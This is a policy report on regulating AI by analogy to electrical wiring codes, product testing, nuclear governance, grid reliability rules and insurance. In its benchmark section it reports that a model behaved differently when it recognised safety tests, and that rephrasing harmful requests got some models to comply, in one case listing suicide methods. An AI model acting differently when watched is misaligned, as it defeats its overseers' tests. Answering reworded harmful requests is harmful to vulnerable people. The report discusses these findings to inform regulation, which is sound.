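# Regulating AI by analogy: what electrical, drug, aviation and other safety rules offer, and where they fail

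## What does it mean to regulate AI by analogy?

A regulatory analogy is an argument that governments should oversee artificial intelligence (AI) the way they already oversee another technology or industry. Electrical appliances, drugs, aircraft, nuclear plants and banks all had regulators long before AI did, and people who design AI rules often look to those fields for measures to borrow. How well a measure suits AI depends a good deal on the harm it is meant to prevent.

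When a toaster with a bad power cord shocks its owner, the owner knows at once that something went wrong and which object caused it, and can call the manufacturer. A program that ranks job applications might have a fault that marks down a qualified applicant for a reason unrelated to the job. The applicant gets a rejection or no reply, can't tell from that whether the ranking was fair, and may not even know that a program ranked the applications.

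An American lawsuit comes close to the second case. Job seekers sued Eightfold, which makes software that companies such as Microsoft and PayPal use to vet candidates. According to Fortune (2026), they allege that the company did not let them see or correct the information it held about them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says the allegations have no merit. The plaintiffs compare AI-generated evaluations of applicants to the reports that credit bureaus and background-check firms compile. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to learn that such a report exists, to see it and to dispute it, and the plaintiffs want a court to treat the evaluations as reports under the Act. In AI policy, Eightfold is called the developer because it builds the system, and an employer that uses it on applicants is called a deployer.

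### What people borrow

*AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, defines an analogy as any description of an AI issue that refers to another technology, phenomenon or historical event and treats it as comparable in ways that matter for the response. By that definition, even calling an AI system a "product" is an analogy, because it suggests that product safety law fits the system. The survey warns that it may fit badly, because product safety law can miss risks that arise during development and effects on fundamental rights that aren't consumer harms.

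How much a word sways people is less clear. In a 2011 experiment that the survey cites, participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned toward law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A majority of the second group still favored law and order, though a smaller one than in the first. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes a different problem, fragmentation. Lawmakers who see AI as a tool turn to product liability, those who see it as infrastructure turn to safety regulation, and those who see it as an intermediary turn to platform rules. The resulting laws have no common account of who is responsible for what.

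Unlike a metaphor, a regulatory analogy ends in a recommendation. Recommendations vary in how much they borrow from the older field, and some borrow an entire institution. In *Unsafe at Any Rate* (2007), the law professor Elizabeth Warren observed that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a family could easily refinance into a mortgage with the same odds of putting them on the street. She proposed a new agency for financial products, modeled on the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau three years later, and Warren has since said that its story began with a toaster oven.

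The comparison drew an objection at the time on a blog of The Economist, which Democracy's *Are Americans Too Stupid to Handle Credit on Their Own?* reprinted. The blogger wrote that governments presumably regulate toasters because an ordinary person cannot tell whether the wiring is faulty, and that people use mortgages differently. This is the right sort of objection because the blogger identified the feature that makes the original regime necessary and questioned whether the new case shares it. Warren's essay contains a fair answer. Credit card contracts had grown from about one page in the early 1980s to more than 30 by the early 2000s, so a dangerous term could be as hard to find as faulty wiring.

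Other proposals borrow one tool without the institution that uses it. Nuclear non-proliferation works partly by controlling fissile material, and several AI proposals would control advanced computer chips because they, too, are physical and few firms make them. People designing AI rules can also learn from a past failure without copying any part of the plan. One example is the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body.

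### What the comparisons are good for

Both of those nuclear examples appear in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the most systematic study of such borrowing. It reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or governance to make recommendations about AI. Critics can easily object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the nuclear frame inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

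Hatz argues that much of the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology doesn't depend on the two being alike. Some works borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. One group of researchers, for instance, drew on deterrence theory for the idea of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's computing infrastructure. Other works draw warnings from nuclear history. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and an AI treaty that would freeze one country's lead might meet the same objection. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's secrecy, and one author concludes from this that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time later. Differences between the fields are also useful to study, because they can show why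 a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The comparison also widens the range of options people will discuss. Serious officials once proposed international control of atomic energy, so a proposal for international control of computing power has a precedent, although the atomic plan failed.

This seems right, but it does little to support copying an agency. Hatz says these uses do not require the close similarity that directly transferring a policy would. The proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, attracts the heaviest criticism in the reviewed works, largely because inspectors can find uranium more easily than they can find software. Chip control falls in between. Its proponents concede that chips give off no radiation to detect, and that controlling hardware may come too late once someone releases a trained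 model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

The review covers one field and selected works that had already found something to learn from it, so it documents how people use the analogy but does not establish whether the resulting policies would succeed. Its section on domestic nuclear safety rules is the most optimistic, and those rules need separate treatment. *Analysis of key AI analogies* compares seven popular analogies, including electricity, and finds no precedent that closely matches AI across the fifty or more features relevant to governance. If so, it is more useful to ask what a given regime needs in order to work, and whether those conditions hold for AI, than to ask which technology AI most resembles.

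### Rules before release and rules after harm

Safety regimes differ first in when they apply. Some rules apply before a product is sold. Under approval regulation, which governs new drugs, a company must test its product and then get a regulator's permission to release it. Conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements, is usually lighter. Other rules apply once a product is in use. Post-market monitoring collects evidence of harm, and liability law lets an injured person sue, which gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

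The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety regulation:

- Who knows more about the risk? If companies understand it better than officials do, that favors liability.
- Could the company pay for the harm in full? If it would go bankrupt first, the threat of a lawsuit deters too little.
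- Would anyone sue? A company that expects to escape suit has less reason to take care.
- What does each system cost to run? Courts have an advantage here, as they need to examine conduct only when harm occurs.

For the rejected applicant, the third consideration matters most. People do not sue over a fault they have never heard of, and they may not sue over a known loss if it is small. In an example from Warren's essay, hardly anyone will go to court when each customer loses less than $50 and the lender's contract blocks class actions. The first consideration, however, would ordinarily favor relying on lawsuits, because AI developers usually know more about their systems than officials do. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that it is generally best to combine regulation with liability, because regulators lack information and those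 who cause harm may escape suit or payment. This result comes from a theoretical model, not a measurement, but most of the mature regimes do combine the two.

Safety regulation divides the work among several parties. A standard-setter defines what counts as safe enough, and a tester checks the product against that standard. Inspectors visit the factory or site to see whether practice matches the paperwork. After an accident, an investigator looks for the cause, and a court may decide who pays. One organization can do several of these jobs, but letting a company judge itself carries a risk. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Bengüsu Özcan compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that they meet the limit, and outside inspectors check repeatedly. AI risk management,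 by contrast, relied mainly on self-governance and voluntary commitments, which can leave one developer to choose the limit, run the test and interpret the result.

### Acute, diffuse and accumulating harm

Acute harm happens at a definite moment to identifiable people, as in a fire or a crash. An AI example would be a face-recognition system that gives police a false match, after which they arrest the wrong person. (The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, also uses face recognition as an example, but sorts harms by whether an individual, a group or society at large suffers them.)

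Diffuse harm spreads over so many people that each one's share is small or unnoticeable. Suppose a screening program wrongly lowers the chance of an interview by half a percentage point for each of a million applications. The expected loss is 5,000 interviews. Neither the applicants nor the developer can tell who lost one because of the program, although a statistician with all million records might well detect the pattern.

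Accumulating harm grows from many small effects over time, with no single event to mark it. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) describes this kind of harm in *Collective Societal Risks*. An online marketplace's ranking program might slightly, and lawfully, favor certain sellers every time a customer searches. After some years, new sellers may find it hard to enter the market. The board criticizes EU rules for focusing on identifiable incidents with clear causes, which this kind of harm lacks.

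One AI system can cause several of these kinds of harm. A hiring program, for example, could shut out one disabled applicant entirely, slightly reduce a million others' chances of being hired, and over a decade narrow the range of people who enter a profession. A rule that deals well with the first effect might do nothing about the others.

### Five conditions

The following list of what a safety regime needs is this report's own synthesis. No statute contains it, and it is broader than the conditions Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have proposed for drug-style approval of AI.

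1. There is a definable thing to regulate.
2. Its hazard is measurable.
3. Harm shows, and someone can trace it to its source.
4. The people affected can notice the harm and complain.
5. Some body is able to force a correction.

If a thing can be defined and its hazard measured, a standard-setter can write a rule and a tester can apply it before release. The rest of the list matters when the test misses something. Somebody then has to notice the harm, trace it, complain, and obtain a correction, with each step depending on the one before. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes most of these steps as naming (recognizing that an experience was an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). One of its examples is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that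 they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and the disease became a basis for compensation only once they stopped doing so.

Most potential disputes, they reported, drop out at these early steps. So cheaper courts and free lawyers help people who already know they have a grievance, but may do nothing for the rest. A right to appeal an automated rejection has the same weakness if the applicant does not know that automation was involved. In AI policy, the later steps are together called contestation, which means challenging a decision or practice before its maker, a regulator or a court, with a real chance of changing it.

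The chain does not have to hold for every victim. If a thousand toasters have the same bad cord and only one owner in a hundred calls the manufacturer, the manufacturer still gets about ten calls, and examining one cord may be enough to explain the problem in all thousand toasters. A rejected applicant's complaint is much less informative, because good programs reject people too. Someone has to compare many applicants to find a fault. Auditors and researchers can sometimes do this without any complaint if they can get the data, so a weakness in the fourth condition does not necessarily break the chain.

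A recent toaster oven recall illustrates every item on the list. CPSC's *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 11,480 ovens sold in the United States. The thing to regulate is easy to define, since every oven is model NB-G200 and has that number on a plate at the back. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the wider class of goods, IEC (2019), covers toasters and similar portable cooking appliances rated up to 250 volts. The hazard is also measurable. An earlier edition of the standard, IEC (2002), includes tests for leakage current, insulation strength and surface temperature.

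In the Panasonic case, a fiberglass sleeve did not adequately cover the power cord's insulation, and the fault tripped circuit breakers or outlets. Four owners reported tripped breakers or outlets and one reported an oven that had stopped working, all before any known fire or injury. The system does not depend on owners alone, because CPSC rules require manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report dangerous defects immediately. Panasonic offered a full refund. Such offers are backed by the power, described in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), to order a firm to warn the public and to repair, replace or refund a hazardous product.

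So the toaster meets all five conditions, but its regulation is still imperfect. Online retailers sold the Panasonic oven for about a year and a half, so whatever checks came before sale did not catch the problem with the cord. Recalls also depend on owners responding. After Toastmaster recalled up to 8,857 toasters whose heating elements could stay on after the toast was done, CPSC (1991) had to repeat the warning a year later because owners had returned only seven percent of them.

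## How did electricity become safe, and can AI copy it?

Fire insurers did much of the early work of making electricity safe, because they paid when buildings burned. New York's insurers adopted wiring rules in 1881. By 1906 the United States also had a national wiring code, a testing laboratory and a safety label backed by factory inspections.

### Fires and rival rulebooks

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes this assurance and counts at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. In *125 and Counting*, Earley (2021) writes that one group of insurers reported electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. Electricians made up their own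 rules as they worked, and their rules seldom matched.

That October the New York insurers adopted five rules, which fill about a page in the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*. Wires had to conduct 50 percent better than the planned number of lights required, so that at a given current they gave off a third less heat than a wire that only just met the need. They also needed two coats of insulation, had to be kept a minimum distance from each other and from metal, and had to be easy for inspectors to see. A building that took its current from outside needed a shut-off at the point of entry. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply with a description of the lamps, at least three feet of the wire, and an electrician's certificate of how much current the wire could carry.

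In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Company predicted that the rules would become national. It also complained that fires from arc lamps, which make light with a spark between two carbon rods, had prejudiced insurers against its own enclosed bulbs.

British engineers wrote their rules in 1882. According to the printed rules, the council of the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians appointed a committee on May 11 that year. *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*, published by the society's successor, the IET, gives that day in its opening line as the date the rules were published. That must be a slip, since the same history later says the committee presented its 19 rules in June. Nine of them dealt with wiring and three with danger to people.

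Engineers wrote their wiring rules in about six weeks, but persuading insurers to accept them took more than thirty years. By 1899 Britain had at least 26 sets of wiring rules, and a contractor wiring one house might have to satisfy both the electricity supplier's and the insurer's. More than 50 insurers had adopted the engineers' rules by 1916.

### Edison's case against alternating current

In New York, electrocution became as great a worry as fire. High-voltage wires hung over the streets, and many carried alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. Harold Brown, an engineer who campaigned against AC, counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. In *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* (1889), he blamed AC for the increase. But his list came from newspapers and correspondence, and electric lighting was spreading fast,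 so the counts can't show that AC was more dangerous per lamp or mile of wire.

Edison had a stake in the answer because his company sold low-voltage direct current (DC), while Westinghouse and other rivals sold high-voltage AC, which could carry power farther on thinner, cheaper wire. The Edison Electric Light Company had already issued a booklet, *A Warning*, that reprinted reports of gruesome deaths from AC.

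In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on the wires above a Manhattan street while thousands watched. A few days later more than a thousand of the city's electric lights went dark, as History News Network recounts. In his letter the following week, Brown wrote that the AC stations were still waiting for a court to rule on an injunction before they could restart.

In November, Edison published his own remedy in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*. He proposed limiting DC to 600 or 700 volts and wrote that he would personally prefer to ban AC altogether. He opposed the popular demand to bury the wires, arguing that their insulation would fail underground and carry the danger into houses. He argued both points by analogy. He wrote that nobody would make a nitroglycerine factory safe by putting it underground, and that the city already limited the pressure in steam boilers and inspected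 them regularly, so it should also limit electrical pressure (voltage).

The boiler analogy was reasonable. Higher voltage is more dangerous, other things being equal, and officials can measure it. But Edison's own system never exceeded 220 volts, so his limit would not have restricted it, while taking away his rivals' main advantage. He denied wanting a monopoly and pointed out that he had protested when his own company bought AC patents. Even if he was sincere, he was wrong that AC had to be abandoned. Engineers made it safe with better wiring and equipment, and it is still the basis of the power grid.

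AI companies will have similar opportunities. For example, after someone seriously misuses a model whose weights anyone can download, a company that keeps its own weights private might call for a ban on releasing model weights. The company could be right, but the misuse alone wouldn't prove it. Someone would still have to show that releasing the weights caused the harm and that a narrower rule wouldn't have prevented it.

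### Merrill's laboratory and the national code

William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who worked as an inspector for Boston's fire insurers, urged them to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they turned him down. In 1893 Chicago's insurers brought him in to inspect the World's Columbian Exposition, which had miles of new wiring behind walls of plaster and jute. They had considered refusing to cover the fair, and agreed to at least partly because of his inspections, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories. Small electrical fires broke out, but UL Research Institutes' *Our History* records no major one.

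Merrill then set up a laboratory above a fire station, with modest support from two insurers' associations. His first test report, dated March 24, 1894, covered an asbestos paper that its maker described as fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found it fireproof but absorbent, and unsuitable as electrical insulation. The laboratory incorporated in 1901 as Underwriters' Laboratories, now known as UL.

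The asbestos result was correct, but the test covered only fire. UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and its fibers later killed people who breathed them in, a danger no fire test could have revealed.

Meanwhile, the United States had five wiring codes that contradicted one another. In March 1896, 23 people met in New York to replace them, including Merrill and representatives of insurers, architects, telegraph companies and electrical manufacturers. The minutes, which Earley quotes, include a complaint that London's rules were so conservative they would stagnate the whole business. The group combined what it considered the best parts of the five codes and of German and English rules, and sent a draft to 1,200 people for comment. The National Board of Fire Underwriters published the *National Electrical Code* in 1897.

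The code and the laboratory soon depended on each other. In 1899 the National Board of Fire Underwriters issued a supplement listing approved electrical fittings and told electricians to use no others. A manufacturer would have trouble selling a switch that was not on the list, even though no law required a test.

### A heater, a wire and a breaker

Suppose a company wants to sell a new electric heater. It sends samples to a laboratory such as UL, whose engineers try to make them fail. In 1916 a test took about a month on average, and about half of all products passed. The manufacturer paid either way. Inspectors also visit the factory, because later heaters might have thinner wire than the samples. In 1906 UL began to label products that passed both kinds of check, and by 1923 it was issuing fifty million labels a month.

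The heater also needs a safe outlet. The National Electrical Code sets out how electricians should install wiring in homes, businesses and factories, and it becomes binding when a state or city adopts it. A local inspector checks the electrician's work. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL's product standards, says they are also voluntary for manufacturers until an official code refers to them, and then they become law.

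The last layer is the circuit breaker, which works by simple arithmetic. Power in watts equals voltage times current in amps, so an American household circuit rated at 15 amps and 120 volts can supply

120 × 15 = 1,800 watts.

A 1,500-watt heater draws 12.5 amps, which is within the circuit's 15-amp limit. If someone plugs a 1,000-watt appliance into the same circuit, the total rises to 2,500 watts, or about 21 amps. The heat in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the wires inside the wall now produce nearly twice as much heat as they would at 15 amps. After a short delay, the breaker trips and cuts off the current, regardless of who plugged in the second appliance, why they did it, or whether either appliance was ever tested in a laboratory.

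A 15-amp breaker protects the wires, but it won't save a person who touches a live one, because a far smaller current can kill. The British rules therefore require many sockets to have a second device that cuts the power when about 30 milliamps, one five-hundredth of 15 amps, leaks out of the circuit. Even with all these layers, home electrical fires in the United States still kill about 390 people a year, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

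### What would the amps be in AI?

Current is convenient to regulate because it causes the heat that starts electrical fires, a cheap instrument can measure it, and the currents drawn by appliances on the same circuit add up.

AI has no general equivalent. Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, which may be a useful sign of what the model can do, but computing power doesn't cause harm in the way that current causes heat. A small hiring program can discriminate against thousands of people, while a much larger model used to write poetry may do little harm. Regulators also can't work out the risk of two programs used together by adding up their separate risks. One program that finds people's addresses and another that writes convincing letters may each be fairly harmless, but a fraudster could do a lot of damage with both.

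A laboratory that tests a sample heater has to worry that the next thousand will have thinner wire. It would not have this problem with an AI model, because copies of a model are identical. But the developer can replace the model overnight, and each deployer can give it different instructions, data and tools. A tester can also list the few ways people misuse a heater, such as covering it, knocking it over or getting it wet, but can't make such a list for a language model, because it accepts almost any text.

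Circuit breakers are the most promising part of the comparison, at least for some uses. A bank could block any payment above $500 from an AI agent that shops on a customer's behalf. If a room gets too hot, a thermostat could override the AI program that controls the building's cooling. Like a circuit breaker, these limits work from outside the AI system and don't depend on it behaving well.

Automatic shutoffs would do little about a hiring program that slightly marks down qualified applicants, because no single ranking looks wrong. If the program disadvantages disabled people, for instance, an automatic alarm would need data on which applicants are disabled, whereas a circuit breaker needs no information about the people it protects. Switching the program off would also come too late for applicants who had already lost interviews.

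Language models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests. This safeguard isn't much like a breaker, because the refusal comes from the same model whose behavior is in doubt. Someone has to test whether the training worked, and such tests are harder to trust than tests of heaters.

### Crash tests and benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which testers score a model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI laws and policies mistakenly treat benchmarks like crash tests for cars. Engineers know which physical factors determine what happens in a crash, so if a car protects its passengers at 100 kilometers per hour, they can expect it to do so at lower speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may answer a slightly different version of it later.

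They tested this with 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests based on government regulations and company policies. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters, punctuation and the introductory sentence but keeping the meaning. They gave all the versions to 11 models with openly available weights, and another model judged the 35,200 responses. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and worst phrasings. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap was as high as 20 points, or 32 of the 160 requests. Llama 3 8B listed suicide methods in response to one phrasing but refused another phrasing of the same request.

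Chance widens the gap between the best and worst of 20 results. But when the researchers compared phrasings in pairs, a median of 24 percent of the pairs differed significantly, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance alone, so the effect appears to be real. It is less clear how far the effect extends to the most capable models, because the largest model tested had about 70 billion parameters.

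The best reply is that a laboratory could do as Stanovsky and colleagues did and word every request in hundreds of ways. It could then grade the model on its worst result, much as UL's engineers look for the conditions that break a product. A failure reveals a real defect, even if a pass proves nothing. Testers can also estimate how often a model fails without understanding why. If they draw 3,000 requests at random from real use and find no failures, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000.

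This reply is enough to justify testing, but the tests still lack the guarantee that crash tests get from physics. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 failures a day. The estimate also holds only while people keep using the model in the same way, and someone who wants a dangerous answer will try different phrasings until one works rather than pick one at random.

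A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. Adding more phrasings would not solve this problem if they all still looked like tests. Merrill did not face this problem with electrical products, because a heater behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a bedroom.

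### UL's certificate for AI

UL Solutions, the commercial company that grew out of Merrill's laboratory, launched a service to certify AI-based products on November 3, 2025 (UL Solutions, 2025). Its criteria, called UL 3115, include robustness, reliability, transparency, privacy, security, fairness and freedom from bias. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", which the company uses for new technologies that have no established UL standard yet.

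UL Solutions (2026) awarded the first two certificates in March 2026, one to Qcells for an AI agent that helps data centers manage their energy use and one to Omniconn for a system that runs smart buildings. The electrical analogy suits both systems well because their hazards involve things like power and temperature, which instruments can measure and an operator can limit from outside the AI system.

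The company announced the service as "testing and assessments", but so far it has not tested products the way Merrill did. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said the company was working entirely from documents that customers submit, with no physical testing. He also said in the same interview that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which seems to conflict with that. The New York insurers of 1881 relied on paperwork too, but they also asked for a three-foot sample of the wire.

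Reviewing documents is still somewhat useful, because a reviewer might discover that nobody can override the system or that the developer has no process for checking updates. But a reviewer is unlikely to find a fault that the developer has missed, and finding such faults is a large part of an independent laboratory's job.

The certificate is also narrower than the familiar mark suggests. Brady (2026), writing in Fortune, described the promise of the UL mark on products like toaster cords as "This won't kill you." Slone said that UL Solutions does not declare AI safe in a broad sense, and that a certificate applies to one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time. Those limits are an honest way to deal with software that keeps changing, but a shopper who sees the mark may not know about them. Fairness is another difficulty because it has no agreed limit comparable to 30 milliamps.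 Two competent reviewers could define it differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring program.

### Regulating AI developers like grid operators

Wiring codes and product tests protect people at the point of use. The power grid has separate rules, because a failure there can affect millions of customers who did nothing to cause it. In an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Christopher Covino proposes the grid rules as a model for companies that develop AI.

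After the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, Congress put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in charge of grid reliability but left an industry association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, to write and enforce the standards. The commission approves the standards and can request new ones. Grid operators must comply with them, and they cover dangers as different as cyberattacks and geomagnetic storms.

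Covino complains that American proposals concentrated on deployers, such as banks and hospitals. He compares this to regulating drivers but not carmakers. A hospital should have a backup generator, but the power company should also have to keep the electricity on. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could grow into a standards body like the one for the grid.

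The comparison works well for sudden failures of a model that many businesses depend on. If a developer's security fails or a bad update breaks its model, thousands of deployers may have trouble on the same day, and none of them could have prevented it. The comparison works less well because the AI industry has yet to show it can police itself. The grid's industry association had decades of experience before Congress gave its standards legal force, and its members share physical lines, so one operator's mistake can black out its neighbors. AI developers have a weaker reason to police each other, since a rival's failure may bring them customers. Covino concedes that critics will worry about lax standards and industry capture, and wants a technically competent government body to keep strong oversight of the industry association.

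Grid standards also address failures that people notice, such as power cuts. An AI service can run without interruption for years, and so meet a reliability standard, while treating some of its users unfairly.

### Rules for each use

The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) draws a different lesson from electricity, arguing that governments should not regulate AI as a single technology. No country set up a Department of Electricity in 1900 to write one code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters. Building codes cover wiring and product safety rules cover toasters, and both address electrical hazards alongside other risks. The article argues that, in the same way, officials who already regulate factories, warehouses and delivery vehicles should update their rules for AI, and no single agency should oversee every use of it.

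Electrical regulation combines common rules for shared parts with separate rules for particular products. The National Electrical Code covers "residential, commercial, and industrial buildings", as IEEE's *National electric code* notes, so an office and a factory share one set of basic wiring rules. The grid has its own standards.

Stanovsky and colleagues also favor rules by use, but their reason is that regulators can't rely on benchmarks to tell whether a model is safe. They want regulators to decide which applications are dangerous instead. In high-risk ones, such as medical diagnosis and legal decisions, a human would have to oversee the system and auditors would examine its real outputs. Lower-risk applications would need only warnings and similar information for users. Regulators would not have to keep up with the inner workings of each new model. The plan is weakest for lower-risk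 applications, which include programs that recommend content. Any harm from these programs probably accumulates over time, and a warning label will not do much about that.

Regulating by use makes good sense for much of AI. An employment regulator knows what unlawful discrimination is, and a medical regulator knows what harm a missed diagnosis can do. But a general-purpose model differs from electric current, which is the same in a toaster and a hospital scanner. Most of the danger from electricity depends on the equipment and how people use it, whereas a language model's own tendencies and errors carry over into every product built on it.

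Suppose an employment regulator finds that a company's hiring program ranks disabled applicants too low, and orders the company to stop using it. If the fault comes from a model that landlords and lenders also use to screen people, the order doesn't help their applicants. Someone would have to trace the fault to the developer, require a correction and warn everyone else using the model, and a regulator whose authority covers only employers can't do that.

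## Can insurers and private certifiers police AI as they did wiring?

One insurer could cover many of the companies that use a faulty model, even if no regulator has authority over all of them. When the model causes a loss, the insurer pays, so it has a reason to find the fault, warn its other customers and charge more to anyone who ignores the warning. Fire insurers had the same reason to care about wiring. Several startups and a few large insurers now hope to do something similar for AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight, for example by paying bills or changing software.

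### How a discount pays for a precaution

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often losses happen and how much they cost, so it collects records of past claims. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money from every loss it prevents. It can therefore gain by demanding precautions, inspecting its customers and paying for research that no single customer would fund. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner earns nothing from the neighbors' safety, but an insurer that covers most of the neighborhood does. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, a startup that sells insurance for AI agents.)

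Suppose a bookkeeping firm lets an AI agent pay its clients' bills. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that the agent sends $1 million to a fraudster and the clients sue to get it back. The expected loss is

0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 a year.

The insurer adds a quarter for its costs and profit, which makes the premium $25,000. If an employee approves every large payment, the chance falls to 1 percent and the premium to $12,500. The approvals cost $8,000 a year, so the firm still saves $4,500.

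An uninsured firm with only $300,000 in assets might not buy the approvals. It can't lose more than it has, so halving the risk is worth just $3,000 a year to it. It wouldn't pay $12,500 for insurance either, unless its clients or the law required it. If they did, the discount would make the approvals worth buying.

All this depends on the insurer knowing whether anyone really checks the payments. Otherwise it will charge careful and careless firms the same, and the $8,000 will earn no discount. Insurance may then increase the danger, because a firm that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard.

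Insurance discounts have a good record in at least one branch of medicine. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anesthesiologists began pooling old claims to study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC. The claims project is widely credited with much of the improvement, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from other medical progress. Deaths under anesthesia are also easy to notice, so the insurers had plenty of claims to study.

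### Insurers ask to leave AI out

Mainstream insurers have mostly responded to AI by seeking permission not to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three exclusions for generative AI available. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

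More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. It cites an April news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests.

An insurer that is allowed to exclude AI from its policies might not do so. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described most insurers as still silent on AI, meaning that their policies neither include nor exclude it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Trout and colleagues estimated that, as of March, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure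 to AI agents was in silent coverage. Because insurers haven't priced that risk, a careful company gets no discount under silent coverage.

An AI exclusion gives a company no discount for being careful. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and CSIS points out that a defendant could lose its coverage merely because the plaintiff mentions AI. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). New York's insurers also limited what they would cover in 1881, but they set rules that people could follow to qualify for coverage.

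CSIS reproduces a table that checks 14 AI risks against eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Discrimination claims over AI hiring tools are among the few that companies can still insure, under employment practices policies, but the law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI coverage in those policies too.

### AIUC-1 and the specialist insurers

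A few insurers sell explicit AI coverage. Since 2018 Munich Re has offered policies that pay out if an AI system's error rate exceeds a level agreed with the customer. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Those limits might be enough for a bookkeeping firm, but they are much smaller than the risks the largest developers face. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of coverage in 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

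AIUC comes closest to copying Underwriters Laboratories. It launched in July 2025 with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared the plan to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

The standard has more than 50 requirements, covering areas from security to effects on society. An outside auditor examines the vendor's policies and records once a year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter. Schellman, the first firm to do these audits, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. This is a much more serious check than UL Solutions was doing for its own AI certificate, which involved only reviewing a customer's documents. Quarterly tests also make sense because a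 developer can replace an agent's model overnight, although a lot can change in three months.

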